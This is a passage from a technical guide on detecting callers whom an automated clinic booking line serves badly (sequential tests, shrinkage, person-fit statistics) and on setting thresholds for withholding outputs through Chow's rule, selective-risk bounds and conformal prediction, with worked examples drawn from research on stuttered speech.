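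Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that allows a decision after any observation. The operator picks two failure rates to tell apart, here 5% (served well) and 30% (served badly). The operator also picks two tolerable error rates, here α = 5% for flagging a caller who is served well and β = 10% for missing one who is served badly. The software then keeps a running total for each caller, starting from 0:

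1. After a failure, it adds ln(0.30/0.05) ≈ 1.79.
2. After a success, it adds ln(0.70/0.95) ≈ −0.31.
3. If the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α) ≈ 2.89, it flags the caller.
4. If the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)) ≈ −2.25, it clears the caller.
5. Otherwise it waits for the next turn.

A failure, a success and another failure bring the total to about 3.3, which is enough to flag the caller. Eight successes in a row would instead bring it to about −2.4, which is enough to clear the caller, but seven are not quite enough. On average, a decision takes about 9 turns for a caller with a 30% failure rate and 11 for one with a 5% rate.

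These thresholds are approximate. Wald assumed the total would land exactly on a threshold, but in practice it usually jumps past, as Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*. The thresholds guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than α + β. At the clinic's settings the test happens to do better than planned, with about 3% false flags and 8% misses. An operator who needs a guarantee for each rate separately can use ln(1/α) ≈ 3.00 and ln β ≈ −2.30, and the two sequences above would still flag and clear the caller. In a coin-tossing example in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), this stricter version needed about 138 tosses on average, compared with 280 for a fixed-length test.

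A false-flag rate of 5% applies to well-served callers, who are the large majority, so many flags can be false. A failure, a success and another failure multiply the odds that a caller is badly served by about 27. If 2% of callers are badly served, someone flagged after those three turns still has only a 35% chance of being one of them. The test is also indecisive about callers whose failure rate lies between the two rates it compares. At a failure rate near 15%, the evidence from failures and successes almost cancels out, and the test would flag only about four in ten such callers, though the software fails them three times as often as it should.

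Short calls are a more practical problem. *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues, 2011) describes trials of an AT&T telephone service in which 97% of calls had five exchanges or fewer. Wald's test would flag only about 35% of the badly served callers within five turns. The clinic would therefore have to carry each caller's total over to the next call, which means storing what may amount to an inference that the caller has an impairment.

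### When the software can't see its failures

So far we have assumed that the software can tell whether each turn failed. In a live call it has only a detector, perhaps built from confidence scores or a second recognizer. Suppose the detector flags 70% of failed turns and 10% of successful ones. It then flags 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 13% of turns for a well-served caller, whose failure rate is 5%, and 0.30 × 0.7 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 28% for a badly served one, whose failure rate is 30%.

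Each firing now adds only ln(0.28/0.13) ≈ 0.77, and each silent turn subtracts 0.19. Flagging a caller takes at least four turns, even with a firing on every turn, and clearing one takes 12 silent turns in a row. The average decision takes a little over 30 turns, around three times as many as when the software could detect its failures.

False firings weaken the evidence more than missed failures do. A firing would be worth 0.94 if the detector caught every failure but still fired on 10% of successes, and 1.42 if it still caught only 70% of failures but fired on just 2% of successes. An operator judging a person over many turns should usually prefer a detector that rarely fires on successes to one that catches a few more failures.

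The calculation also assumes that, among callers the software serves equally well, a failure on one turn doesn't change the chance of failure on the next. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) notes that without this assumption a test with two thresholds is generally no longer the most efficient one. Dependence between turns can also raise the false-flag rate. If a bad phone line makes a turn fail half the time after a failure, the chance that a typical caller's first two turns both fail rises from 0.25% to 2.5%, and two failures are enough for a flag. Callers can also cause runs of failures. Walker and colleagues cite research in which people slowed down after the software misunderstood them, which led to more errors because the recognizer had not been trained on slow speech.

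A newer method, developed for AI agents, avoids the assumption by learning from whole sequences. In *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), another model scores each of the agent's steps. From a few hundred labeled runs, the method learns how much more likely a sequence of scores is in a failing run than in a successful one. It then sets the threshold using the highest value this ratio reached in each of a separate set of successful runs. With at least 59 runs in that set, the operator can be 95% sure that no more than 5% of successful runs will cross the threshold.

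A clinic could apply the method by treating each caller's history as a run. It would need 59 histories from well-served callers, in addition to the examples used for learning. That study did not test the method on users, and the guarantee would cover only callers like those in the sample.

### Shrinking a new user's estimate

Besides deciding between two rates, an operator may want an estimate of a person's own failure rate. The raw rate is erratic at first. Someone whose only request went wrong has a rate of 100%. Shrinkage pulls the estimate toward the population average until the person's own record is long enough to outweigh it:

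estimated rate = (k + mμ)/(n + m)

Here k is the number of failures in n turns, μ is the population average, and m is the number of turns that the average counts for. The less people differ from one another, the larger m should be.

Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can delay recognition of a rare user. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023) shows how far such users can be from the average. It reports tests of an Apple speech system whose endpointer, the component that decides when a speaker has finished, was set to cut off 3% of utterances from the general population. For 41 people with moderate or severe stuttering, the endpointer cut off an average of 23.8% of utterances, with a standard deviation of 19.7 percentage points. For seven of them, it cut off more than 50%.

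That spread corresponds to an m of about 3.7. The paper gives no spread for the general population, but a standard deviation of 2.4 points would correspond to an m of about 50. Suppose a new user has had three of five utterances cut off.

| Starting assumption about the user | Estimated cut-off rate |
|---|---|
| None (raw rate) | 60% |
| Member of the general population (μ = 3%, m = 50) | 8% |
| Person with moderate or severe stuttering (μ = 23.8%, m = 3.7) | 45% |
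| 99% chance of the first group, 1% chance of the second | 28% |

If the estimate starts at the general average, it would take 68 utterances to reach 30% for a user whom the system cuts off half the time. Many people would have given up by then. The last row of the table shows a remedy that doesn't require asking anyone about their speech. The operator assumes from the start that the system cuts off a small group of users much more often than others, and uses the evidence to estimate how likely it is that the user belongs to that group.

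### Repeats, corrections and hang-ups

Software can log many of callers' reactions to failures as they happen. Walker and colleagues used such logs from 4,692 calls to predict which calls would go wrong, either because the customer hung up, a human monitoring the call took over, or the system completed the wrong task. The logs included the length of each utterance, the system's confidence and the number of repeated prompts. After one exchange, their program predicted the outcome correctly for 69.6% of calls, compared with a baseline of about 67%. After two exchanges, it was correct for 80.3%. The first exchange alone barely improved on the baseline, which fits the arithmetic of the sequential test.

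Earlier turns provide context for a user's latest message, as well as more evidence. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024) studied 555 real conversations with an automated system that booked appointments and transferred callers. Three people labeled each conversation as frustrated or not, with only moderate agreement. Given just the caller's last utterance, GPT-4o had a macro-F1 score of 0.67, where 1 is perfect. Given the whole conversation, it scored 0.86 and found 96% of the frustrated callers, though about a quarter of the callers it labeled frustrated were not. It did poorly on conversations of up to three turns.

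The company's own rule, which looked for insults and angry words, found 1% of the frustrated callers. Callers often expressed frustration through context and repetition rather than explicitly.

Frustration doesn't always mean the model is failing, since a caller may be annoyed because the clinic has no free slots. All the other usual signs can have innocent explanations too.

| Sign | How a recognition failure leads to it | What else causes it |
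|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The caller says the date again after a mishearing | Turning down several slots with "no"; repetitions in stuttered speech |
| Rephrasing | The caller tries words the software might recognize | Changing a request; avoiding a word that is hard to say |
| Correction | "No, the fifteenth" | A slip of the tongue; a change of plan |
| Timeout | The software doesn't detect the caller's speech | Looking for a diary; a silent block; leaving the phone |
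| Being cut off | The software takes a pause for the end of the turn | A click or noise that makes the caller stop; a lost connection |
| Abandonment | The caller gives up | No suitable slot; an interruption; having already learned what was needed |

A clinic can work out how much weight to give each sign by comparing how often it occurs among badly served and well-served callers in a labeled sample. If hang-ups are twice as common among badly served callers, a hang-up adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the total. But one failure often produces several signs. If the software cuts a caller off, the caller may repeat the request and then correct the booking. Adding all three signs as if they were separate would count the same failure three times.

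*TRACE* (2026), a system that looks for dissatisfied users in records of conversations with AI agents, gives each sign a weight of 0.5, 0.8 or 1.0, multiplies the weight by its confidence in the sign, and keeps only the largest result. If that result is 0.7 or above, it passes the session on for investigation. Keeping only the largest result prevents double counting, but a sign with a weight of 0.5 can never reach the threshold, even if it occurs in every turn. The design therefore discards runs of weak evidence, which are the most informative evidence about a person.

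The other design uses simple counts, as in the patent application *System and method for utilizing confidence levels in automated call routing* (Bushey, Knott and Martin, 2006). The system counts events such as too much speech or low recognition confidence, and transfers the caller to a person after two events of one kind or three in total.

In a short call, this rule behaves much like Wald's test, which flags a caller whose first four turns include two failures. But successes never lower the counters, so in a long call, occasional failures can add up and flag a caller who rarely has them. Over 20 turns, a caller with a 5% failure rate has a 26% chance of at least two failures and an 8% chance of at least three.

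### What people who stutter experience

Stuttering shows how much these signs can reveal and how much they can miss. Lea and colleagues surveyed 61 people who stutter. Of the 59 who were familiar with voice assistants, 61% said they would use them more if the assistants didn't cut them off, and 37% often or always revised what they said because of recognition errors. Of those who had been cut off, 77% blamed a pause or block, a moment when the speaker can't get the next sound out. An earlier diary study of 11 people, which Lea and colleagues summarize, also found that users repeated and reworded their requests.

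The recordings support these accounts and show that the type of stuttering affects how the system fails. People who blocked more often had more utterances cut off (a rank correlation of 0.64), but blocks were not significantly related to word error rate. Repetitions of part of a word were correlated with word error rate (0.85), and most of the errors were extra words. A clinic that watched only for timeouts and interruptions would tend to find callers who block and miss those who repeat syllables.

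Speech recognition worked well for some people with a severe stutter. Average word error rates were 4.8% for people with a mild stutter, 13.6% for moderate and 49.2% for severe, but 27% of those with a severe stutter had a rate below 10%. The software in these tests dates from 2022 or earlier, so current error rates may well be lower.

Interruptions were fairly easy to fix. When Lea and colleagues set the endpointer using recordings of other people with a moderate stutter, it cut off only 2.5% of utterances, but the wait after a typical utterance grew by about 1.7 seconds.

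A single session can mislead, because stuttering varies. Two-thirds of the people in the survey said that their speech changed from day to day. In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026), most of the 40 people who stutter said they stuttered much more in high-pressure or formal situations. A call to a clinic could easily be one of those, so the booking line may serve someone badly even if their phone assistant works well at home. An operator who clears a caller after one good session should therefore start a new test later.

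The absence of these signs is even weaker evidence. About 42% of the people Toyin and colleagues surveyed didn't use voice-based AI, and people who never call leave no repeats or hang-ups to count. Some people who do call hide their difficulty. *Cripping AI* (2026) points out that a speaker can sound fluent by replacing every word they block on. A caller who blocks on "fifteenth" might ask for "the Thursday" instead, and the call would look smooth in the log even if Thursday was their second choice.

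### Person-fit statistics

Educational testing has a different way of combining evidence about a person, which looks at the pattern of successes rather than their number. A testing model gives the probability P<sub>i</sub> that someone of a certain ability will answer question i correctly. A person-fit statistic measures how well the actual answers match those probabilities. One of the most popular is

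l<sub>z</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> (X<sub>i</sub> − P<sub>i</sub>)w<sub>i</sub> / √(Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>²P<sub>i</sub>(1 − P<sub>i</sub>)), with w<sub>i</sub> = ln(P<sub>i</sub>/(1 − P<sub>i</sub>))

where X<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Large negative values mean that the person missed questions that should have been easy and got hard ones right. Suppose a student gets the first two of five questions wrong and the other three right.

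| Probability of a right answer | Weight w | Answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | Wrong | −1.98 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | Wrong | −1.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | Right | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | −0.41 | Right | −0.24 |
| 0.2 | −1.39 | Right | −1.11 |

The contributions add up to −4.28, and dividing by the standard deviation of 1.06 gives an l<sub>z</sub> of about −4.0. A student who got the three easiest questions right and the other two wrong would also score three out of five, but would have an l<sub>z</sub> of 1.0. In *A Two-Step Method Based on lz\*, for Identifying Effortful Respondents*, Chen, Liu and Liu (2026) use the conventional cut-off of −1.645, which should flag 5% of people who fit the model. The 5% figure assumes that l<sub>z</sub> follows a bell curve, which requires a test much longer than five questions.

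The 5% also assumes that the person's true ability is known. In practice the tester estimates ability from the same answers, and this makes the probabilities fit those answers better than they should. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, shows that l<sub>z</sub> then varies less than a standard bell curve, so the usual cut-off flags too few people. The corrected version, l<sub>z</sub>*, subtracts

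(Σ<sub>i</sub> P′<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub>)² / I

from the quantity under the square root, where P′<sub>i</sub> is how fast the probability rises with ability and I is the information the test gives about ability. In the simplest testing model, this changes the example only to about −4.1, because the easy and hard questions nearly balance. The correction is larger when most of the questions are easy for the person, or most are hard.

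Even a very low value doesn't show what caused it. *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* lists guessing, cheating and a different approach to the questions, and notes that patients may answer a health questionnaire unevenly because one part of their health is much worse than the rest. The student with an l<sub>z</sub> of −4.0 might have copied the last three answers. The student might also be good at mathematics but reading in a second language, and have missed the first two questions because they were long word problems. If the answers were spoken, a speech recognizer might have misheard the first two. In either of the last two cases, it would be wrong to accuse the student of cheating.

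Most of the evidence on accuracy is about people who answer carelessly or at random. According to *Careless responding detection revisited*, one experiment and several simulations support using l<sub>z</sub> to find careless respondents. *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* shows that l<sub>z</sub> is most sensitive to random answers and less sensitive to other patterns, such as choosing the same option every time.

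Detection also gets worse when unusual respondents are common. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which l<sub>z</sub>* detected 96% of such respondents when they made up 10% of the sample, but 76% when they made up 30%, because their answers had distorted the estimated difficulty of the questions. Chen and colleagues therefore first group respondents by behavior and estimate difficulty from the group that seems to be making an effort. This improved results when people had answered many questions without effort.

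Detection rates for two related statistics, infit and outfit, varied even more in simulations reported in *A Comparison of Classical and Modern Measures of Internal Consistency*. When random responders made up a tenth of the sample and guessed on half the questions, both statistics detected almost all of them. When half the sample guessed on a tenth of the questions, infit detected 13% of them and outfit 30%.

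None of these studies tested whether person-fit statistics find people whom an automated scorer or recognizer serves badly, and the formula suggests they would miss many. If a scorer marks down all of a second-language writer's answers, the writer looks like a weaker student whose answers fit the model well. A clinic could calculate l<sub>z</sub> for its callers by treating requests as test questions, with "yes" as an easy one and an unusual surname as a hard one. The statistic would flag a caller whose surname the software gets right but whose "yes" it keeps missing. If the software misheard a caller on every kind of request, but most often on hard words, the errors would fit the expected pattern, and only a count of failures would reveal the problem.

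## Setting the threshold for withholding an output

Low confidence or a run of failed turns helps a caller only if the clinic acts on it. But each booking the software withholds takes up a receptionist's time and keeps the caller waiting, so the clinic has to decide how likely an error must be before the software withholds a booking.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a transfer to the receptionist costs 4 minutes of people's time, and a wrong booking costs 20 minutes to put right. If a booking has a probability e of being wrong, using it costs 20e on average, while withholding it always costs 4. Withholding is cheaper when 20e > 4, or e > 0.2. In general, the operator should withhold an output when

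e > (cost of withholding) / (cost of an error)

Chow derived this rule in papers of 1957 and 1970. The losses can be measured in minutes, money or any other unit, because only their ratio matters. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a general version for errors of different sizes. The operator withholds an output when its expected loss exceeds the loss from withholding it. The loss from withholding should include any mistakes the receptionist makes.

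Overconfidence makes the rule use outputs it should withhold. If the software gives a date a confidence of 0.85, the expected loss from using it appears to be 20 × 0.15 = 3 minutes, which is less than the 4 minutes lost by withholding it, so the software books the slot. If such dates are right only 70% of the time, the true expected loss is 20 × 0.30 = 6 minutes. The clinic then loses an extra 2 minutes on average with each such booking, and the caller bears much of that loss. The gap between apparent and true loss was wider in the earlier temperature-scaling example, where a confidence of 0.966 would make the expected loss appear to be only 0.7 minutes.

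Errors in confidence do no harm if they leave an output on the same side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability of being right is above 0.88 or above 0.96. Operators should therefore check how often outputs with stated confidence just above the threshold are right, and check this separately for users the model may serve badly.

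The same arithmetic applies to evidence about the caller. In the sequential test, a failure, a success and another failure left a 35% chance that the caller was badly served. The next turn therefore has about a 14% chance of failing (0.35 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.05). If a failed turn wastes 20 minutes and only one turn remains, carrying on loses 2.8 minutes on average, and the clinic should not transfer the caller. If three turns remain, carrying on loses about 8 minutes on average, because one transfer would have spared the caller all three turns. The threshold for transferring a caller should therefore be lower early in a long call than near the end.

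### Risk-coverage curves

Many operators can't put a number on these costs. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. An operator can instead compare possible thresholds on a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the outputs used (selective risk) against the share of outputs used (coverage). *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits the curve to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010.

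To build one, the clinic sorts checked bookings from most to least confident and accepts them one at a time. The table shows this for ten bookings. In each row, the last column gives the total cost of accepting the bookings down to that row and withholding the rest.

| Confidence | Booking | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0% | 36 |
| 0.97 | Wrong | 20% | 50% | 52 |
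| 0.96 | Right | 30% | 33% | 48 |
| 0.94 | Right | 40% | 25% | 44 |
| 0.92 | Right | 50% | 20% | 40 |
| 0.89 | Right | 60% | 17% | 36 |
| 0.84 | Right | 70% | 14% | 32 |
| 0.75 | Wrong | 80% | 25% | 48 |
| 0.62 | Right | 90% | 22% | 44 |
| 0.51 | Wrong | 100% | 30% | 60 |

Using the seven bookings with the highest confidence minimizes the total loss, and Chow's rule gives the same result with a threshold of 0.8. A clinic that wanted a selective risk below 10% could use only one booking in ten, because the error at 0.97 has higher confidence than nearly all the correct bookings. If that error was booking the caller with dysarthria for the fifth, no practical confidence threshold would have prevented it.

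With ten bookings, a single error can move the curve by 50 points, so a real curve needs hundreds of bookings. The curve is also a good way to compare confidence scores. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores on the same image classifier, which had 1,000 categories. When they accepted 60% of its outputs, the error rate was 10% if they ranked outputs by the highest probability and over 20% if they ranked them by how much the answer varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network.

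### Putting a bound on selective risk

A threshold's 3% error rate on a test sample may be partly luck, especially if the operator tried several thresholds and kept the best. El-Yaniv and Wiener began with an extreme version of the problem. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) describes their program as one that never makes a mistake, because it answers only when every rule that still fits the training data gives the same answer. This requires data without noise, so the method can't be used on telephone calls.

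Geifman and El-Yaniv allow errors but limit how common they can be. The operator chooses a target error rate and a small probability δ of exceeding it. The procedure then has five steps.

1. Collect labeled outputs that the model did not train on, and sort them by confidence.
2. Pick a threshold, and count the outputs above it (n) and the errors among them (k).
3. Find the error rate b at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability δ/t, where t is the number of thresholds the search will try: Σ<sub>j=0</sub><sup>k</sup> C(n, j) b<sup>j</sup>(1 − b)<sup>n−j</sup> = δ/t.
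4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold, which accepts more outputs. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time. A sample of 1,000 takes about ten tries.

Suppose the clinic has checked 1,000 bookings, and at one threshold the software would use 800 of them, 24 wrongly, for an observed risk of 3%. If the clinic had fixed the threshold in advance, it could be 95% sure that the true risk was below about 4.2%. Because it tried ten thresholds, that bound rises to about 4.9%, which just meets a target of 5%.

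On a standard collection of images in ten categories, the classifier was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it had to answer for every image. When the method was given a target error rate of 1%, the classifier answered for 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered for 96% and got 4.9% of those wrong. Newer methods for language models use similar logic. For example, the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses the most permissive threshold for which the upper bound on the error rate still meets the target.

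All these bounds assume that future cases come from the same source as the sample. For the clinic, that means the same recognizer, similar phone lines and the same mix of callers. In the earlier example with 80 completed bookings, callers with dysarthria made an eighth of them. If their share doubled to a quarter, the overall selective risk would rise from 5% to 8.6% without any change in the software.

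A threshold can allow too many errors when the questions differ from those used to set it, as two tests on language models show. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set one threshold for everyone, then changed the mix of easy and hard questions. Error rates exceeded the agreed limit in up to 47% of trials. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, calibrated a filter on one set of trivia questions to release only answers with at least a 65% chance of being right. Of the answers it released, 23% were wrong on new questions from that set and 63% were wrong on questions from another set. Automatic grading inflated both figures by rejecting some correct answers with unexpected wording, but the second is still far above the 35% the threshold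 was meant to allow.

A caller whose speech is unlike anything in the clinic's sample is like the second set of questions. The bound may hold for the clinic's callers as a whole but not apply to that person.

### Conformal prediction

Instead of withholding a doubtful answer, an operator can use conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a simple version that works with any model. With 19 checked calls and a target of 90%, the clinic would proceed as follows.

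1. For each checked call, take the probability the recognizer gave to the correct date and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the recognizer did badly.
2. Sort the 19 scores and take the one in position (19 + 1) × 0.90 = 18. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For a new call, keep every date whose score is at most 0.70, which means every date with a probability of at least 0.30.

If the recognizer gives "fifth" a probability of 0.55 and "fifteenth" 0.40, the set contains both, and the software can ask which one the caller meant. If "fifth" has a probability of 0.95, the set contains only "fifth", and the software can book that date.

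If the new call is like the other 19, the score of its correct date is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the set contains the correct date. This guarantee holds even if the recognizer's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor recognizer will produce large sets.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples, so the clinic's own sample may give a higher or lower figure. With 19 calls, there is about a 1 in 20 chance that the true figure is below 77%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend a sample of about 1,000, which usually gives between 88% and 92%.

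The guarantee also averages over sets of different sizes. Suppose half of calls produce a single date, and the longer sets always contain the right date. Then 20% of the single dates can be wrong without breaking the guarantee, and the software books single dates without asking. An operator who cares about errors among the outputs that are used needs a bound on selective risk.

The coverage guarantee is an average over people. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population. If the prediction sets always contain the right answer for the large group and never for the small one, they still meet a 90% target exactly.

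### Why no guarantee can hold for every input

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, built on work by Lei and Wasserman to prove that no useful method can give every input its own 90% guarantee without assumptions about the data. The result applies to inputs that almost never recur exactly, such as sound recordings. A method with such a guarantee must include any given answer in its sets at least 90% of the time, however wrong that answer is. For a choice among 31 dates, its sets would contain about 28 dates on average.

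The reason is that a finite sample can't rule out a rare exception. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a short proof, which can be applied to the clinic. Suppose there is a clear recording of "the ninth", and a world identical to ours except that one call in a million is exactly this recording and the right date for it is the twentieth. A sample of 1,000 calls would include the strange call less than 0.1% of the time, so the clinic can hardly ever tell which world it is in. But the guarantee has to hold in both. The set for this recording must therefore include the twentieth at least 90% of the time in the altered world, and at least 89.9% of the time in ours. The same argument works for every other date and for arbitrarily rare exceptions.

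It would be absurd to suppose that a clear "ninth" has some other correct answer, and an operator could reasonably assume that similar recordings have similar answers. That kind of assumption makes guarantees for individual inputs possible as the sample grows. But it is least safe for the people who most need protection. If a recognizer represents one caller's "fifteenth" almost exactly as it represents other people's "fifth", two recordings with similar representations have different answers, and the operator can't detect this from a sample that doesn't include that caller.

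Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, studied a weaker guarantee, one that must hold for every possible subgroup above a certain size instead of for every input. One way to get 95% for every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population is to aim for 99.5% overall, since even if all the errors fell on one such subgroup, they would affect only 5% of it. The resulting prediction sets are very large, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better. To protect every possible 2% of callers at the 90% level, the clinic would need 99.8% overall.

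### Guarantees for groups and for repeat callers

Guarantees become practical when the operator names the groups in advance. The operator runs the same procedure separately on each group's labeled examples to set that group's threshold. Vovk showed that the guarantee then holds within each group, on average over its members. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends this to overlapping groups, such as older callers and callers with strong accents.

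A group needs about 1/α labeled examples before its prediction sets can exclude anything, where α is the tolerated error rate, so a 5% rate requires about 20. Bounding selective risk requires more: to be 95% sure that the risk is below 5%, the clinic needs 59 bookings from the group with no errors, or 93 with one error. If the recognizer gets 30% of a group's dates wrong and its confidence scores don't distinguish the errors from the correct dates, no threshold will meet the bound, and the software will withhold every booking for that group. That may well be the right result if the receptionist has time to handle them all.

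Salem and colleagues tested thresholds of this kind on multiple-choice science questions, grouped by subject and estimated difficulty. Two of their three small language models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer questions than with a single threshold. On a harder set of questions, one of those models answered none. When the researchers grouped questions without using difficulty, violations returned to 11%, the same rate as with a single threshold.

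That last result suggests choosing groups by what causes errors. The clinic could group calls by how far the speech is from the training data, or by how many turns have failed so far, both of which can be measured during the call. Diagnosis would be a weaker choice, because error rates vary so much among people with the same diagnosis.

The smallest possible group is one person, and Vovk's result allows a guarantee for someone who keeps coming back, because the operator can collect labeled examples from that person. The simplest method in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) uses only the person's own data. For an error rate of α, it gives informative sets only with more than 1/α − 1 examples, which means more than 9 for a 10% error rate and more than 19 for 5%. A patient who books three times a year would take over three years to provide enough examples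 even for the 10% rate.

*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) combines a few observations from a new group with data from many earlier groups. If each caller counts as a group, the clinic could use a new caller's first few checked bookings to adjust the prediction sets for that caller's next booking. The guarantee is still an average over callers, and it assumes that the new caller is like a random draw from the earlier ones. The method could improve predictions for a caller with dysarthria, but it would not guarantee 90% coverage for that caller.

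### Fixed, percentile and stakes-based thresholds

An operator can start from the costs, a target error rate or a target coverage. Franc and colleagues proved that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which withholds the outputs with the highest expected loss. In the table of ten bookings, a confidence threshold of 0.8, a maximum risk of 15% and a minimum coverage of 70% all keep the same seven, but the choice among them matters when conditions change.

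| Threshold | Example | What stays steady | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Withhold bookings with confidence below 0.8 | The standard each booking has to meet | More transfers than the receptionist can take |
| Percentile | Withhold the least confident 10% | The number of transfers | Bad bookings pass on bad days, and good ones wait on good days |
| Stakes-based | Withhold when the chance of error exceeds the ratio of the costs | The balance between the two costs | Wrong cost estimates, or overconfidence at high confidence levels |

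*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) notes that a percentile threshold suits a service limited by how many cases people can handle. Texas uses one in its state tests. Suppose a clinic gets 100 calls a day and the receptionist can take ten, so the software transfers the ten calls with the lowest confidence. If a network fault pushes 30 calls below a confidence of 0.8, the software will still complete 20 of them. On a day when only four calls fall below 0.8, it will transfer six callers unnecessarily.

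A percentile also makes one caller's treatment depend on who else is calling. A person with a 15% chance of a wrong booking might be sent to the receptionist on Monday but not on Tuesday, when more callers are hard to understand. A fixed threshold avoids this, but it can send nearly all of some people's calls to the receptionist and can widen the gap in error rates between groups.

Stakes-based thresholds apply Chow's rule with losses that differ between requests, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) does. Suppose withholding an output wastes 4 minutes. If a wrong surgery date wastes 200 minutes, the software should withhold any booking with more than a 2% chance of being wrong. If a wrong answer about opening hours wastes 5 minutes, it should answer unless the chance of error exceeds 80%. The strict threshold is hard to verify, because the clinic needs 149 correct bookings in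 a row at that level of software confidence to be 95% sure that their error rate is below 2%.

Quicker checks also lower the threshold. If asking "the fifteenth, is that right?" takes half a minute and reliably exposes a mistake, it is worth asking whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.5/20, or 2.5%. The clinic could ask about most doubtful dates and transfer only the callers whose dates are still in doubt afterwards.

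### Letting a language model decide when to abstain

An operator can tell a language model to abstain when unsure. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gave models the option of not answering multiple-choice questions. The models behaved as if they compared their confidence with a threshold, and they also responded to thresholds the researchers specified. But an operator who relies on a model's own threshold doesn't know where it is, and it varies between models. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions. The models' decisions also depended partly on the confidence they would state in words, which separated right answers from wrong ones less well than their token probabilities did.

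Terven and colleagues used Qwen3-14B, a small model by 2026 standards, to compare this approach with a threshold outside the model. They tested each method at confidence thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 and combined the results.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|
| State the threshold in the prompt | 79% | 43% |
| Filter answers by calibrated confidence | 20% | 23% |
| Filter answers with a trained error predictor | 31% | 14.5% |

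Training the model itself to abstain, with rewards that penalized mistakes, gave inconsistent results. In the version trained on the widest range of thresholds, raising the requested threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by only 2 percentage points. An external filter at least lets the operator move the threshold and see how coverage and errors change.

The trained predictor needed 2,000 labeled questions, plus 500 for calibration. Despite its advantage, it was still unsafe on unfamiliar material, and 43% of the answers it released on the other set of questions were wrong. Releasing no answers would have scored better under the researchers' method, which weighed mistakes against correct answers.

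## Choosing where to send the user

When the clinic's software withholds a booking, the caller still needs an appointment. Transferring all these callers to the receptionist is simple, but it takes minutes when asking the caller a short question might be enough, and the receptionist won't always understand the caller better than the software did. The alternatives fix different failures and require different things from the caller. The delays in the table are rough guesses for the clinic.

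| Path | What it repairs | Delay | Burden on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | Passing noise, a cough, a word lost on the line | 15 seconds | Small once, heavy if it keeps failing |
| Confirm one doubtful word | One wrong date or name | Half a minute | Has to notice the mistake and reject it |
| Switch to typing or a keypad | Any speech recognition error | A minute or more | Needs working hands and, for typing, the written language |
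| Use a larger or different model | Errors the second model doesn't share | Seconds | None |
| Use a personalized model | Errors caused by a lasting speech difference | None during the call | Recording hundreds of phrases beforehand |
| Correct the transcript | Garbled words that the context gives away | Seconds | None, unless the correction adds a mistake |
| Transfer to a person | Errors the person doesn't share | Four minutes, or longer with a queue | Waiting, and explaining everything again |

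### Asking the caller to repeat

Asking again works when the cause of the error is gone by the second attempt. If a passing truck drowned out "fifteenth", the caller repeats it and the recognizer gets a clean recording.

A lasting speech difference will still be present when a caller repeats a date, so the recognizer is likely to get it wrong again. Suppose that, for one caller, it misrecognizes three out of every ten dates 90% of the time and the other seven 4% of the time. Its average error rate for that caller is about 30%, but after it gets a date wrong once, the chance that it will get the same date wrong again is 82%.

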